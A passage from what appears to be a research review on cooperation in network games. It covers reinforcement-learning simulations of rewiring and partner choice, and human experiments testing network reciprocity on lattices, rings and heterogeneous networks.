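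Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, reached a different conclusion with agents that kept exploring in 5% of their moves. They trained 32 agents for 100,000 rounds on each of 300 networks, with b/c = 5. Each agent used its own neural network to estimate the values, met randomly chosen neighbours, and saw only the opponent's previous move.

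| Type of network | Less mutual defection | More mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Few links | Complete in most runs with more than about six neighbours per agent |
| Small-world | Below 60% if the average path exceeds 3.5 links | Above 90% if it is under 3 |
| Scale-free | At most 60% if the average path exceeds 3 links | Above 80% in many runs if it is under 2.5 |

Son and colleagues explain the effect of density in terms of the discount factor, γ. An agent with many neighbours seldom faces the same kind of opponent for long, so the later reward for cooperating with a reciprocator becomes less certain, as if γ were smaller. With b/c = 5, cooperation stops being advantageous once γ falls to 0.2, in line with the condition above. Both this result and the b/c > k rule imply that sparse networks favour cooperation, but for different reasons.

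The small-world networks all had the same number of links, so density can't explain the differences among them. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths. However, redirecting the links of a ring also breaks up its triangles, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Networks that determine who depends on whom

In these models, a link only determines who plays whom, but in a supply chain it also determines who needs whose help. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, built such a chain into a two-dimensional world and trained deep-learning agents to work in it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each unit it processes at its own centre. Each time it processes a unit, there is a 25% chance that the centre breaks down, and a repair takes two agents. An agent has to leave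 its own centre to help with another's repair.

The agents first learned to process units and then to help repair centres upstream of their own, presumably because a broken centre upstream cuts off their supply. Later, one pair of agents began helping to repair each other's centres, and then another pair did, without any extra reward for reciprocity. When Bakker and colleagues moved the centres further apart, helping took more effort and reciprocity became more important.

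They also compared two layouts, each with four centres. In the first, the group earned 234 and 26% of incoming units left the chain fully processed, compared with 198 and 8% in the second. Despite the higher total, one agent in the first layout earned only 4, because no other agent had a reason to repair its centre, while two agents on another branch earned 55 and 48 by repairing each other's. In the second layout, one agent could form a reciprocal pair with either of two others, so several outcomes were stable and earnings varied widely between runs.

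A network can also represent whose welfare an agent cares about. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) used networks this way in Cleanup, a game in which agents pick apples. The apples grow only if someone removes waste from the water supply, but cleaning itself earns nothing. Each agent's reward was its own apples plus those of the neighbours it cared about. The networks included seven five-agent shapes, including a star, a ring and a complete network, and larger networks with 7, 9 and 20 agents.

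The researchers scored each agent's role on an index from 0 (only picks apples) to 1 (only cleans).

| Neighbours the agents care about | Who cleans | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours | At least one of the agents with the most neighbours | 1 for the hub of the star; 0.998 and 0.992 for the best-connected agents in networks of 7 and 9 |
| Those in a triangle with the agent | At least one member of each clique | 0.983–0.999 for cleaners; 0.007–0.166 for members who pick apples |
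| Those on the shortest path to the critical connector | Agents other than the critical connector | 0.007–0.032 for the connector |

The critical connector is the agent that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other agents. Everyone's reward then depends on the connector's apples, so it can leave the cleaning to the others.

In a star network, the hub ends up cleaning when agents care about all their neighbours. As an invented example, suppose that an agent loses 10 apples by cleaning and each of the other four agents gains 4. The hub counts all four gains, 16 apples in total, so it does better by cleaning, while a leaf counts only the hub's gain of 4 and does better by not cleaning. In the simulations, the best-connected cleaners also collected the fewest apples. When agents cared only about their cliques, agents outside the cliques picked apples without cleaning, since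 the waste removal helped everyone.

These agents already care at least partly about others, so the study shows which agents make the sacrifices that cooperation requires, not how cooperation arises among selfish agents. Caring about others also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group. In a second game, Harvest, agents share apples that regrow slowly, and an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another. In most of the five-agent networks, at least one of the best-connected agents penalised others heavily, which Gao and Ventresca interpret as protecting its neighbours' apples from overuse. In the star network, the hub learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the leaves penalised one another indiscriminately, and the group did worse than on any other network.

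### The speed of rewiring

Agents that can choose their links can also respond to a defector by leaving. In 2006, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts combined copying with fixed rules for changing partners, and Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak published a model in which agents copy successful neighbours and make and lose links at fixed rates. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) describes the ratio of rewiring speed to strategy-change speed as decisive in this line of work. In the model by Pacheco and colleagues, everyone ends up cooperating only if links change fast enough.

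The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why the ratio matters. A link between two cooperators earns each of them 2 per round, while a link to a cooperator earns a defector 3. Suppose agents reconsider their strategies every 20 rounds. If cooperators keep their links with each other but take 4 rounds to leave a defector, each cooperator earns 40 from a link to another cooperator over the 20 rounds, while a defector earns 12 from a link to a cooperator. If nobody can leave within the 20 rounds, the defector earns 60 instead, and defection looks better.

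Partner choice matters even more for learners than for copiers. An agent that switches to cooperation on a fixed network keeps the same neighbours, but when others choose partners by past behaviour, the switch also changes who will deal with it. The agent can then learn from its own rewards that cooperating brings better partners. For the switch to increase those rewards, the share of its partners who cooperate has to rise by more than c/b, as with copiers. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) notes that current understanding of partner selection relies heavily on simulations, and develops a formal theory for learners that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. It derives which partners an agent can expect to meet and how this changes its rewards.

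### Learning when to cut a link

The argument assumes that agents already know whom to leave. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how they might learn this, using two agents with one possible link. Each agent learned whether to cooperate and, separately, whether to connect. The link existed only if both chose it. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 1. If only one cooperated, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Both received 0 if they both defected or had no link.

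Training lasted 200,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some conditions, the researchers fixed part of one agent's behaviour in advance.

| Fixed behaviour of one agent | No rewiring | Rewiring every second round | Rewiring every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
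| Tit-for-tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation in most runs, but more slowly | Rapid, stable cooperation |
| Connects to cooperators and leaves defectors | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |

Rewiring made the biggest difference when one agent always cooperated. Over an episode, its partner can earn 10 by always cooperating or 20 by always defecting. If the cooperator ends the link after the first defection and doesn't restore it, the defector earns only 2. The agents learned a much looser version of this rule. With rewiring in every round, the always-cooperating agent chose to connect 63% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 40% of the time after it had defected. With half as many opportunities to rewire, the difference almost vanished (33% and 29%).

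Almost no cooperation developed when Ueshima and colleagues let agents rewire their links but stopped them from learning whom to connect with. The agents connected at random, and both agents in a pair wanted the link only a quarter of the time.

The last row of the table shows that leaving defectors doesn't create cooperation by itself either. The agent with this rule could still defect, and both agents soon did. Losing the link then didn't lower either agent's payoff, since mutual defection and having no link both earn zero. The rule may work better in a population of more than two agents, because a cooperator that leaves a defector can look for another partner.

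### How agents learn Out-for-Tat

Fan and colleagues got learners to cooperate without fixing any agent's behaviour in advance. They simulated 100 agents, starting from a complete network. The agents used Sarsa, which is related to Q-learning and learns from the actions an agent actually takes. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator lost 1.

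Over time, most agents learned a rule for breaking links that researchers call Out-for-Tat. It works as follows:

1. Chance selects two linked agents to review their link.
2. Each looks up the other's most recent move, whoever that move was against.
3. Each chooses to keep the link if the other cooperated and to cut it if the other defected.
4. The link survives if both choose to keep it. Either can cut it alone, unless it is an agent's last remaining link.

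The agents could equally have learned to keep every link, cut every link, or leave only cooperators. Making or breaking a link earned no direct reward, so they had to learn these choices from the rewards in later games. Two unlinked agents could form a link if both agreed, but when deciding, each saw only its own last move, not the other's.

Cooperation developed in four phases. In the first 500 episodes, agents learned to defect. From then until episode 7,000, more and more learned Out-for-Tat and became willing to link with strangers. From 7,000 to 10,000, tit-for-tat spread in the games themselves. After that, agents that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat took over. More than 80% of agents cooperated by episode 20,000, and eventually all did.

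The order makes sense because Out-for-Tat brings a quicker reward than tit-for-tat. Suppose a cooperator has ten neighbours, four of whom cooperate. It earns 0.6 per game on average, but 1.67 if it cuts four of its six links to defectors. A defector with the same ten neighbours earns 2 per game at first, but 0.71 if three of the four cooperators leave. Defecting therefore earns more than cooperating only until cooperators cut these links. Tit-for-tat is harder to learn because its reward comes only after partners have reacted to it. Out-for-Tat limits cooperators' losses in the meantime.

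A weakness of Out-for-Tat is that it doesn't distinguish punishment from exploitation. When an agent playing tit-for-tat punishes a defector by defecting, a neighbour who sees only that move will cut the link. This matters less once defectors are rare, because there is then little to punish.

Fan and colleagues varied how often agents reviewed a link while keeping the number of games per episode at 1,500. The speed of rewiring had an unexpected effect.

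| Link reviews per game | Agents cooperating at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | About 40% |
| 0.2 or more | All |

The lower two rows agree with the models from 2006, since agents need to leave defectors quickly, but the high level of cooperation at 0.001 does not fit those models. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the network becoming very sparse, which leaves defectors with few partners. Only about one link was reviewed per episode, but the runs lasted 200,000 episodes and the initial network had 4,950 links, so each pair came up about 40 times. Partner choice can therefore support cooperation in two ways, by letting agents escape defectors quickly or by slowly thinning out the network.

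### Refusing to play on a lattice

An agent that cannot replace its neighbours may still be able to refuse to play with them. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a lattice, each with four neighbours. In every round, an agent chose which neighbours to play with and then made the same move towards all of them. Two neighbours played only if both chose to. The payoffs were those of Nowak and May, with b as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

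When agents learned whom to play, 98.7% ended up cooperating at b = 1.20, but only 29.4% at b = 1.26. When agents copied successful neighbours without choosing whom to play, only 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Among the learning agents, cooperation fell at first in each case, leaving small clusters of cooperators. Where these clusters survived, agents learned to favour cooperating neighbours. In the first ten episodes at b = 1.20, two neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, compared with 45% for two neighbouring defectors. The clusters then grew as defectors lost partners to exploit.

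When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that chose based on the last four rounds maintained cooperation, but cooperation fell from 64% to 19% among agents that used only the latest round.

Part of the success probably comes from the reward that Ren and Zeng gave their agents. It was not simply an agent's own payoff but

$$U = \frac{(m+1)\,\pi - n\,\bar{\pi}}{m+n+1},$$

where m is the number of neighbours making the same move as the agent, n is the number making the other move, π is the agent's payoff averaged over recent rounds, and π̄ is the population's average payoff from the other move.

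This formula can turn the dilemma into a different game. Suppose b = 1.2, everyone plays all their neighbours, and the average payoff from either move is 2. An agent with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 by cooperating and 3.6 by defecting, but its reward is 2 for cooperating and 0.24 for defecting. With one cooperating neighbour, its reward is −0.8 for cooperating and 0.56 for defecting. The best move is now to match the majority of one's neighbours, much as in a stag hunt. The comparison with copiers therefore doesn't isolate the effect of partner choice. A better test uses agents that learned their moves but not whom to play, and these also cooperated less than agents that learned both.

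### What agents know about their partners

More information about partners can also delay cooperation. Son and colleagues ran a second experiment on a complete network of 32 agents, in which each agent chose an opponent based on candidates' past moves. Cooperation became common whether agents saw one, five or ten of a candidate's moves, but it took longer to develop with five or ten. A longer record lets a defector distinguish agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate, and exploit the unconditional cooperators one after another.

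The researchers then also told agents who each opponent was. When agents saw only one past move, the share of games with mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose to play a defector, so it only has to learn how to treat the one victim it has picked. Many agents choose to play a cooperator, which has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. When agents saw five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

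These findings complicate proposals to give artificial agents persistent identities so that they can hold one another to account. Recognising a partner helps an agent avoid or punish a known defector, but it also helps a defector return to an easy victim. How useful identities are seems to depend on how much reliable history comes with them.

### Whether structure or partner choice does more

Partner choice had the larger effect in most of these simulations. In the first experiment by Son and colleagues, agents on the densest random networks, which are close to complete, ended in mutual defection when they played randomly selected opponents. Cooperation became common on a complete network when agents could choose their partners. In the model by Fan and colleagues, partner choice raised cooperation from below 20% to 100%.

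Both comparisons, however, start from dense networks, where learners without partner choice do worst, so they probably overstate how much partner choice would add on a sparse network. A fair test would vary network type and partner choice in the same experiment, which none of these studies did. Even then, their effects would be hard to separate completely, because agents that choose their links also change the network's density and clustering.

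The results also depend on accurate records. Out-for-Tat requires agents to know a neighbour's last move, even if it was against someone else. In the simulations, agents get this information automatically and it is never wrong. A defector that could hide its last move, or return under a new name with a clean record, would keep its partners for longer.

The ease of rewiring also matters. In the model by Fan and colleagues, agents can cut a link without penalty, and strangers remain available as partners. A company that changes a specialised supplier may lose months of production, so it might rationally tolerate some defection. Such losses would slow rewiring, and the dip to 40% cooperation suggests that a modest slowdown could greatly reduce cooperation.

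The choices in these models are also very simple. An agent in the model by Fan and colleagues has two options in each of six situations, so there are 64 possible policies. In the supply chain of Bakker and colleagues, by contrast, an agent can help only by leaving its station, travelling to a broken centre and joining another agent there, but it can't change the chain. Whether agents could learn to help in such a world while also learning which partners to leave is still an open question.

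## Experiments with people playing on networks

People decide by their own rules, unlike the agents in the simulations, which copied or learned by rules that a programmer had chosen. An experimenter can control who meets whom, what each choice pays and what the players see, but has to infer the players' rules from their moves. Experiments on networks therefore test both whether the network raises cooperation and whether people change their behaviour as the models assume.

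### Fixed lattices

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on square lattices of 16 positions, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. People who kept the same neighbours cooperated no more than people whose neighbours kept changing. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed an experiment with the same layout and 400 players. Fifteen groups had fixed neighbours and 10 had changing ones. They also concluded that the lattice did not promote cooperation. The two papers share three authors, so the second may be a reanalysis of the same data rather than a replication.

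The result is only weak evidence against the theory, because b/c was 3 and the b/c > k rule requires it to exceed 4, the number of neighbours. For a group of only 16, the exact threshold from the mathematical results is even higher, at 7.

Traulsen and colleagues also found that people often explored, switching to a behaviour that none of their neighbours was using at the time. This is harder to reconcile with the models, because network reciprocity depends on clusters of cooperators, and a cooperator who defects for no visible reason damages the cluster from inside.

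Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used a network large enough for clusters to form. They placed 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, to reproduce Nowak and May's model as closely as possible. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. In each round, everyone chose one move to play against all eight neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

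The same people went through three parts:

1. In the first 47 rounds, they kept the same neighbours.
2. For the next 60 rounds, the computer reshuffled everyone's position each time.
3. In the last 58 rounds, they had fixed neighbours again.

More than half of the players cooperated at the start of the first part, but cooperation fell and levelled off after about 25 rounds. At the start of the third part, only 32% cooperated, and the decline was shorter. Cooperation stayed around 20% during the reshuffled rounds and settled at roughly the same level in both fixed parts.

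These payoffs correspond to T = 1.43 in Nowak and May's game. In Segovia-Martin's simulations of agents that copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, 88% cooperated on an eight-neighbour lattice at T = 1.45. When Grujić and colleagues simulated this rule on their own lattice, the simulations ended with either no cooperators or nearly full cooperation, depending on the starting conditions, and never near 20%.

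The researchers also tested whether the players' moves fitted the rule of copying the best-paid neighbour. More than 70% did, but with only two possible moves, many would fit by chance. When the researchers reassigned the players' positions at random a thousand times, the real data did not fit significantly better than the shuffled data. In questionnaires afterwards, no player claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

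The σ condition, by contrast, predicts that the lattice will not favour cooperation in this experiment. With eight neighbours, σ is 9/7, so σR is 9, which is less than the temptation of 10. The low cooperation is therefore evidence against unconditional imitation as a description of how people behave, but not against the weak-selection theory.

### Five networks with equal degrees

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested whether clustering affects cooperation among people. Groups of 24 people played ten rounds of a public goods game online. Each person had five neighbours and received 10 points per round. The game multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and their neighbours.

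The five layouts ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random regular network, with a coefficient of 0.09. They all looked the same on a player's screen, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the player's neighbours were connected to one another and to the rest of the network.

Over 23 games, contributions declined in much the same way on every layout and did not differ significantly between layouts in any round. Each layout was used in three to eight games, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a difference as large as those in many simulations.

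This result could mean that people ignored their neighbours, or that they responded to them in a way that clustering doesn't help. To find out which, Suri and Watts gave four of the 24 positions to computer players, spread out so that almost every person had exactly one as a neighbour. People contributed more than in the all-human games when the computer players always contributed everything, and less when the computer players contributed nothing.

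People did respond to their neighbours, but the effect was about as large on the random network as in the separate groups, which have more than ten times as many triangles. Triangles made people's contributions more similar, whether higher or lower. In the clustered simulations, triangles helped cooperation because cooperators in a cluster earned more and others copied them. If people respond to what their neighbours do and not to what those neighbours earn, defection can spread through a close-knit group as easily as cooperation.

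In another 20 games, the four computer players always contributed everything and were placed in two adjacent pairs. People next to two of them contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one had contributed in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby encourages free riding. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in the all-human games, so the generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

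In an earlier experiment by Cassar, groups of 18 cooperated significantly less on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. Suri and Watts object that the difference was about as large in the first 20 rounds as over all 80. Groups that cooperate more at the start tend to keep cooperating more, so the difference may come from who happened to be in each group rather than from the network structure.

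### A lattice and a network with hubs

Neither of these larger experiments included hubs, which had increased cooperation the most in simulations. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. They randomly assigned 625 students to a 25 × 25 lattice, where each had four neighbours, and the other 604 to a heterogeneous network, where each had between 2 and 16.

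The payoffs had the same proportions as before, with R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0. The students first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which each person kept the same number of neighbours but met different people every time. They knew about both parts in advance, and their total earnings ranged from €2.49 to €40.48.

This time the theory predicted that cooperation would do well, because with four neighbours σ is 5/3, so σR + S = 11.7, which exceeds T + σP = 10. But cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% on both networks, then slowly to around 30%. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing on the same networks, gives the human averages over all rounds.

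| Network | Fixed neighbours | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 625 people | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Heterogeneous network, 604 people | 40.5% | 32.2% |

People on the heterogeneous network cooperated 3.7 percentage points more than people on the lattice when neighbours were fixed. The gap was still 3.0 points when neighbours were reshuffled, so lasting clusters around hubs can explain very little of it. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the gap in the fixed rounds to a small difference in how much people cooperated at the start.

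On both networks, people also cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. This difference is harder to interpret because everyone played with fixed neighbours first, so part of it is probably an effect of order. The average for the fixed part includes the cooperative opening rounds, and by the second part the students had already learned how often others defect. The lattice experiment with 169 people returned to fixed neighbours at the end, and cooperation started much lower than it had the first time.

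The experiment was not a full test of the argument for hubs either. The students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, and in simulations hubs lose their advantage when payoffs are averaged over links. Even students who always copied the best-paid neighbour might therefore not have copied hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of neighbours, but few people had many neighbours, so the estimates for them were imprecise.

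### Moody conditional cooperation

The students' next moves depended on what their neighbours had done and on their own last move, not on the payoffs they saw. The same pattern appeared in the earlier lattice experiment, and Grujić and colleagues call it moody conditional cooperation. A person who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again if many neighbours cooperated too. A person who has just defected doesn't respond this way, and may even become slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours do.

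Not everyone followed this rule. In the table below, cooperators and defectors are people who cooperated or defected, respectively, more than two thirds of the time, whatever their neighbours had done. The figures are from the 169 people on the 13 × 13 lattice.

| Type of player | First fixed part | Reshuffled part | Second fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
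| Defectors | 41 | 74 | 69 |

The number of defectors rose sharply when neighbours began to change. Rewarding or punishing a neighbour makes little sense if that neighbour will be gone in the next round. But the number of defectors hardly fell when neighbours were fixed again, so people seem to have kept some of what they had learned.

A simple model shows why a population of this kind might cooperate at the same rate on any network. As an invented example, suppose that a person who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.3 + 0.5x, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. A person who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2. If x is about the same everywhere, the share of cooperators in the next round is

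$$x_{\text{next}} = x\,(0.3+0.5x) + 0.2\,(1-x).$$

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 44%, 34% and 29% in the next three rounds, and settles at 26%. The equation includes neither the number of neighbours nor the payoffs. Clustering makes little difference. If the share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperate were always 10 percentage points above the population average, cooperation would settle at 28%.

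*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) predicted, before the experiment with 1,229 students, that a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators would reach the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The experiment was designed to test this prediction, so the agreement between them is more convincing than if the model had been fitted afterwards.

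The model did not predict the slow decline in later rounds, though. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some conditional cooperators gradually gave up and became defectors. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the same data differently, by assuming that people weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do. The motive behind people's moves can therefore remain uncertain even when the pattern is well established.

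### Stable cooperation on a ring

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, offered a different explanation for the earlier failures, which was that most of those experiments had not met the conditions under which theory predicts that a fixed network will help cooperation. In their own experiments, people played the donation game on a ring. A cooperator paid 10 points for each neighbour, and each neighbour received b points. After each round, people saw their neighbours' decisions and payoffs.

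The first experiment involved 109 students at Yale University, who played in sessions of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of cooperation was 6. Some sessions kept everyone in the same position for 50 rounds, while others reshuffled positions before every round. Cooperation remained high and stable with fixed positions but declined with reshuffled ones, and the difference was significant in the second half of the game.

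The second experiment, with 1,163 people recruited online, varied both the number of neighbours, k (two, four or six), and b/c (2, 4 or 6). Each of the nine combinations had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The condition b/c > k held for ratios of 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and for a ratio of 6 with four.

Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game where b/c exceeded k, and otherwise continued to fall. The difference was clearly significant by the last round. Cooperation was also significantly higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal, but it was no higher where they were equal than where b/c was below k.

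The moves and payoffs fit the proposed mechanism too. Clusters of cooperators formed and lasted only where b/c exceeded k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the other sessions, but not in these.

Because a higher benefit could have made people more cooperative on any network, Rand and colleagues controlled for the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), and the differences remained significant. When they repeated the three favourable combinations but reshuffled people's positions every round, cooperation declined again. A high benefit and few neighbours therefore sustained cooperation only when people kept the same neighbours.

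In groups of 24 people, the exact thresholds for b/c are 2.2 with two neighbours, 5.5 with four and 11 with six. They give the same predictions as the b/c > k rule for all nine combinations. Each threshold is higher than k, which explains why cooperation should fail when b/c equals k. The combination of b/c = 6 with four neighbours only just exceeds its threshold and would fail to do so in a session of 20 people or fewer. Sessions ranged from 15 to 34 people, so comparing small sessions with large ones would further test the theory.

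### Why the results differ

To compare their results with earlier experiments, Rand and colleagues convert other prisoner's dilemmas into an equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio. It is a rearrangement of the σ condition:

$$\frac{T+R-S-P}{T+P-R-S} > k.$$

For the payoffs 7, 0, 10 and 0, the ratio is 17/3, or 5.67. In the public goods game of Suri and Watts, the ratio was effectively 2.67.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Does theory favour cooperation? | Result with fixed neighbours |
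|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | No more cooperation than with changing neighbours |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | Decline on all five networks |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No | Decline to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | Decline to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | Decline to about 30% |
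| Rand and colleagues, three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Stable cooperation |
| Rand and colleagues, six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No | Decline |

This comparison resolves most of the apparent conflict. The first three experiments used conditions in which theory did not predict that a network would help, so their negative results are not evidence against the theory. The largest experiment, with 1,229 students, is the exception.

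Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment had only one network of each type, so it provides just two independent observations. This objection would be stronger for a small group. If influence hardly reaches beyond direct neighbours, as Suri and Watts found, a 625-person lattice contains many distant parts that are nearly independent of each other. An unlucky draw of players is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

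Exploration is a more promising explanation. Rand and colleagues found that cooperators whose neighbours were all cooperating defected at a rate of 5.1% per round where b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% elsewhere. At a rate of 5.1%, the b/c ratio needed for cooperation rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours, and from 4 to 4.99 with four. Their favourable combinations still meet these thresholds. The students' ratio of 5.67 would also be high enough at this rate, but perhaps not at a much higher one.

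Rand and colleagues suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than the older participants in their own study. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues support this by citing evidence from the original experiment that some students may have played without a stable strategy, or even at random.

Exploration may be a result of how well cooperation is doing as well as a cause, which is a problem for this explanation. Rand and colleagues themselves propose that people in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues explored a lot because they correctly judged the conditions unfavourable. If so, the theory can explain a failure as a result of exploration, but it can't predict the failure unless it also predicts how much people will explore.

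They raise a similar suspicion about an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, in which b/c was 5 and some people had four neighbours. The condition held for those people, but cooperation was not stable. Kirchkamp and Nagel had not told participants how the payoffs worked, so participants had a good reason to experiment.

It is also uncertain whether the people on the ring copied successful neighbours, as the derivation of b/c > k assumes. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, say there had been little to no evidence that people imitate more successful opponents in such games. Rand and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, in which people copy no one and keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. This would produce the same threshold, because a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour receives b and pays ck, and so gains if b exceeds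 ck.

But this alternative doesn't fit the other experiments well. With payoffs of 7, 0, 10 and 0, a cooperator never earns less than zero, so people following the break-even rule should have cooperated throughout both Spanish experiments, but they didn't. The rule also doesn't explain why cooperation declined when Rand and colleagues reshuffled positions, since one cooperating neighbour was enough to break even there too.

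The strength of the temptation to defect may matter too. In the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, a student whose neighbours all cooperated earned 43% more by defecting. On the ring, the gain was 20% at b/c = 6 and 33% at b/c = 4. Temptation can't be the whole explanation either, because cooperation declined on the ring when players had six neighbours and b/c = 6, even though the gain was also 20%.

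*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists further possible explanations, including how many people cooperate at the start and where they are in the network. The existing experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. An experiment could test whether the layout matters by comparing many groups on a ring with many on a lattice, keeping the payoffs, degree and participant pool the same. Showing neighbours' payoffs to only half the groups would test whether copying matters.

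The evidence so far supports the claim that a fixed network can stabilise cooperation among people in small groups when each person has few neighbours and the benefit of cooperation is high. Nobody has shown this for hundreds of people on one network. The experiments also do not support the idea that hubs or clustering help by themselves.

### Choosing partners

In all these experiments, people had to treat every neighbour alike. To respond to one defector, they had to stop helping all their neighbours, including those who had cooperated. Rewiring lets people cut their link to the defector without affecting the others.

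*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) used a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, which is below the threshold for cooperation on a fixed network with the experiment's average of 3.25 neighbours. Cooperation failed when links were fixed, as the threshold predicts, and also when people could change their links only rarely. It stayed high when they could change them often. People tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which made cooperating worthwhile and changed the network considerably.

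Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) also found that changing partners promoted cooperation, according to Rand, Nowak and colleagues. Their networks started as separate groups or random regular networks with five neighbours per person, and the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2.2. Partner choice therefore helped in both experiments at benefit-to-cost ratios too low to sustain cooperation on a fixed network. People in Wang, Suri and Watts's experiment still began to defect as the end of the game approached, when losing a partner no longer mattered much.

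The possibility of losing partners also changes how people influence each other. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* compared three kinds of network that gave people different amounts of control over their links. Both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when links were fairly fixed. When people had more control, selfishness still spread but cooperation did not, because people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did.

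On a fixed network, a conditional cooperator surrounded by defectors has little to gain by cooperating. If people can change their links, cooperating may attract better partners, so it can be worthwhile even among defectors. Partner choice thus seems to weaken the cycle in which each person's defection leads conditional cooperators to defect too.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, varied the rate of rewiring in 90 networks with 1,529 people in total. They describe a "Goldilocks" effect, in which cooperation suffers if links change too slowly or too quickly. When links changed slowly, people chose to have many links, even to defectors, possibly because someone who gives up a link may have to wait a long time for another chance to form one.

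By contrast, the reinforcement-learning agents in Fan and colleagues' simulation did well with very slow rewiring, but they had far longer to thin out their network than people who play a few dozen rounds. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people should be able to change partners.

Being able to move away also differs from being able to choose a partner. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma while moving around a grid with empty spaces. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the people at their edges stopped tolerating defectors. On a grid, a cooperator can leave a defector only by moving. Unlike cutting a single link, moving may also mean leaving other cooperators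 behind, and it doesn't stop the defector from following.

People in these experiments cut ties with defectors who had made them lose points, so the results are not direct evidence that rewiring would discourage behaviour that harms only outsiders.

### Programs that suggest links

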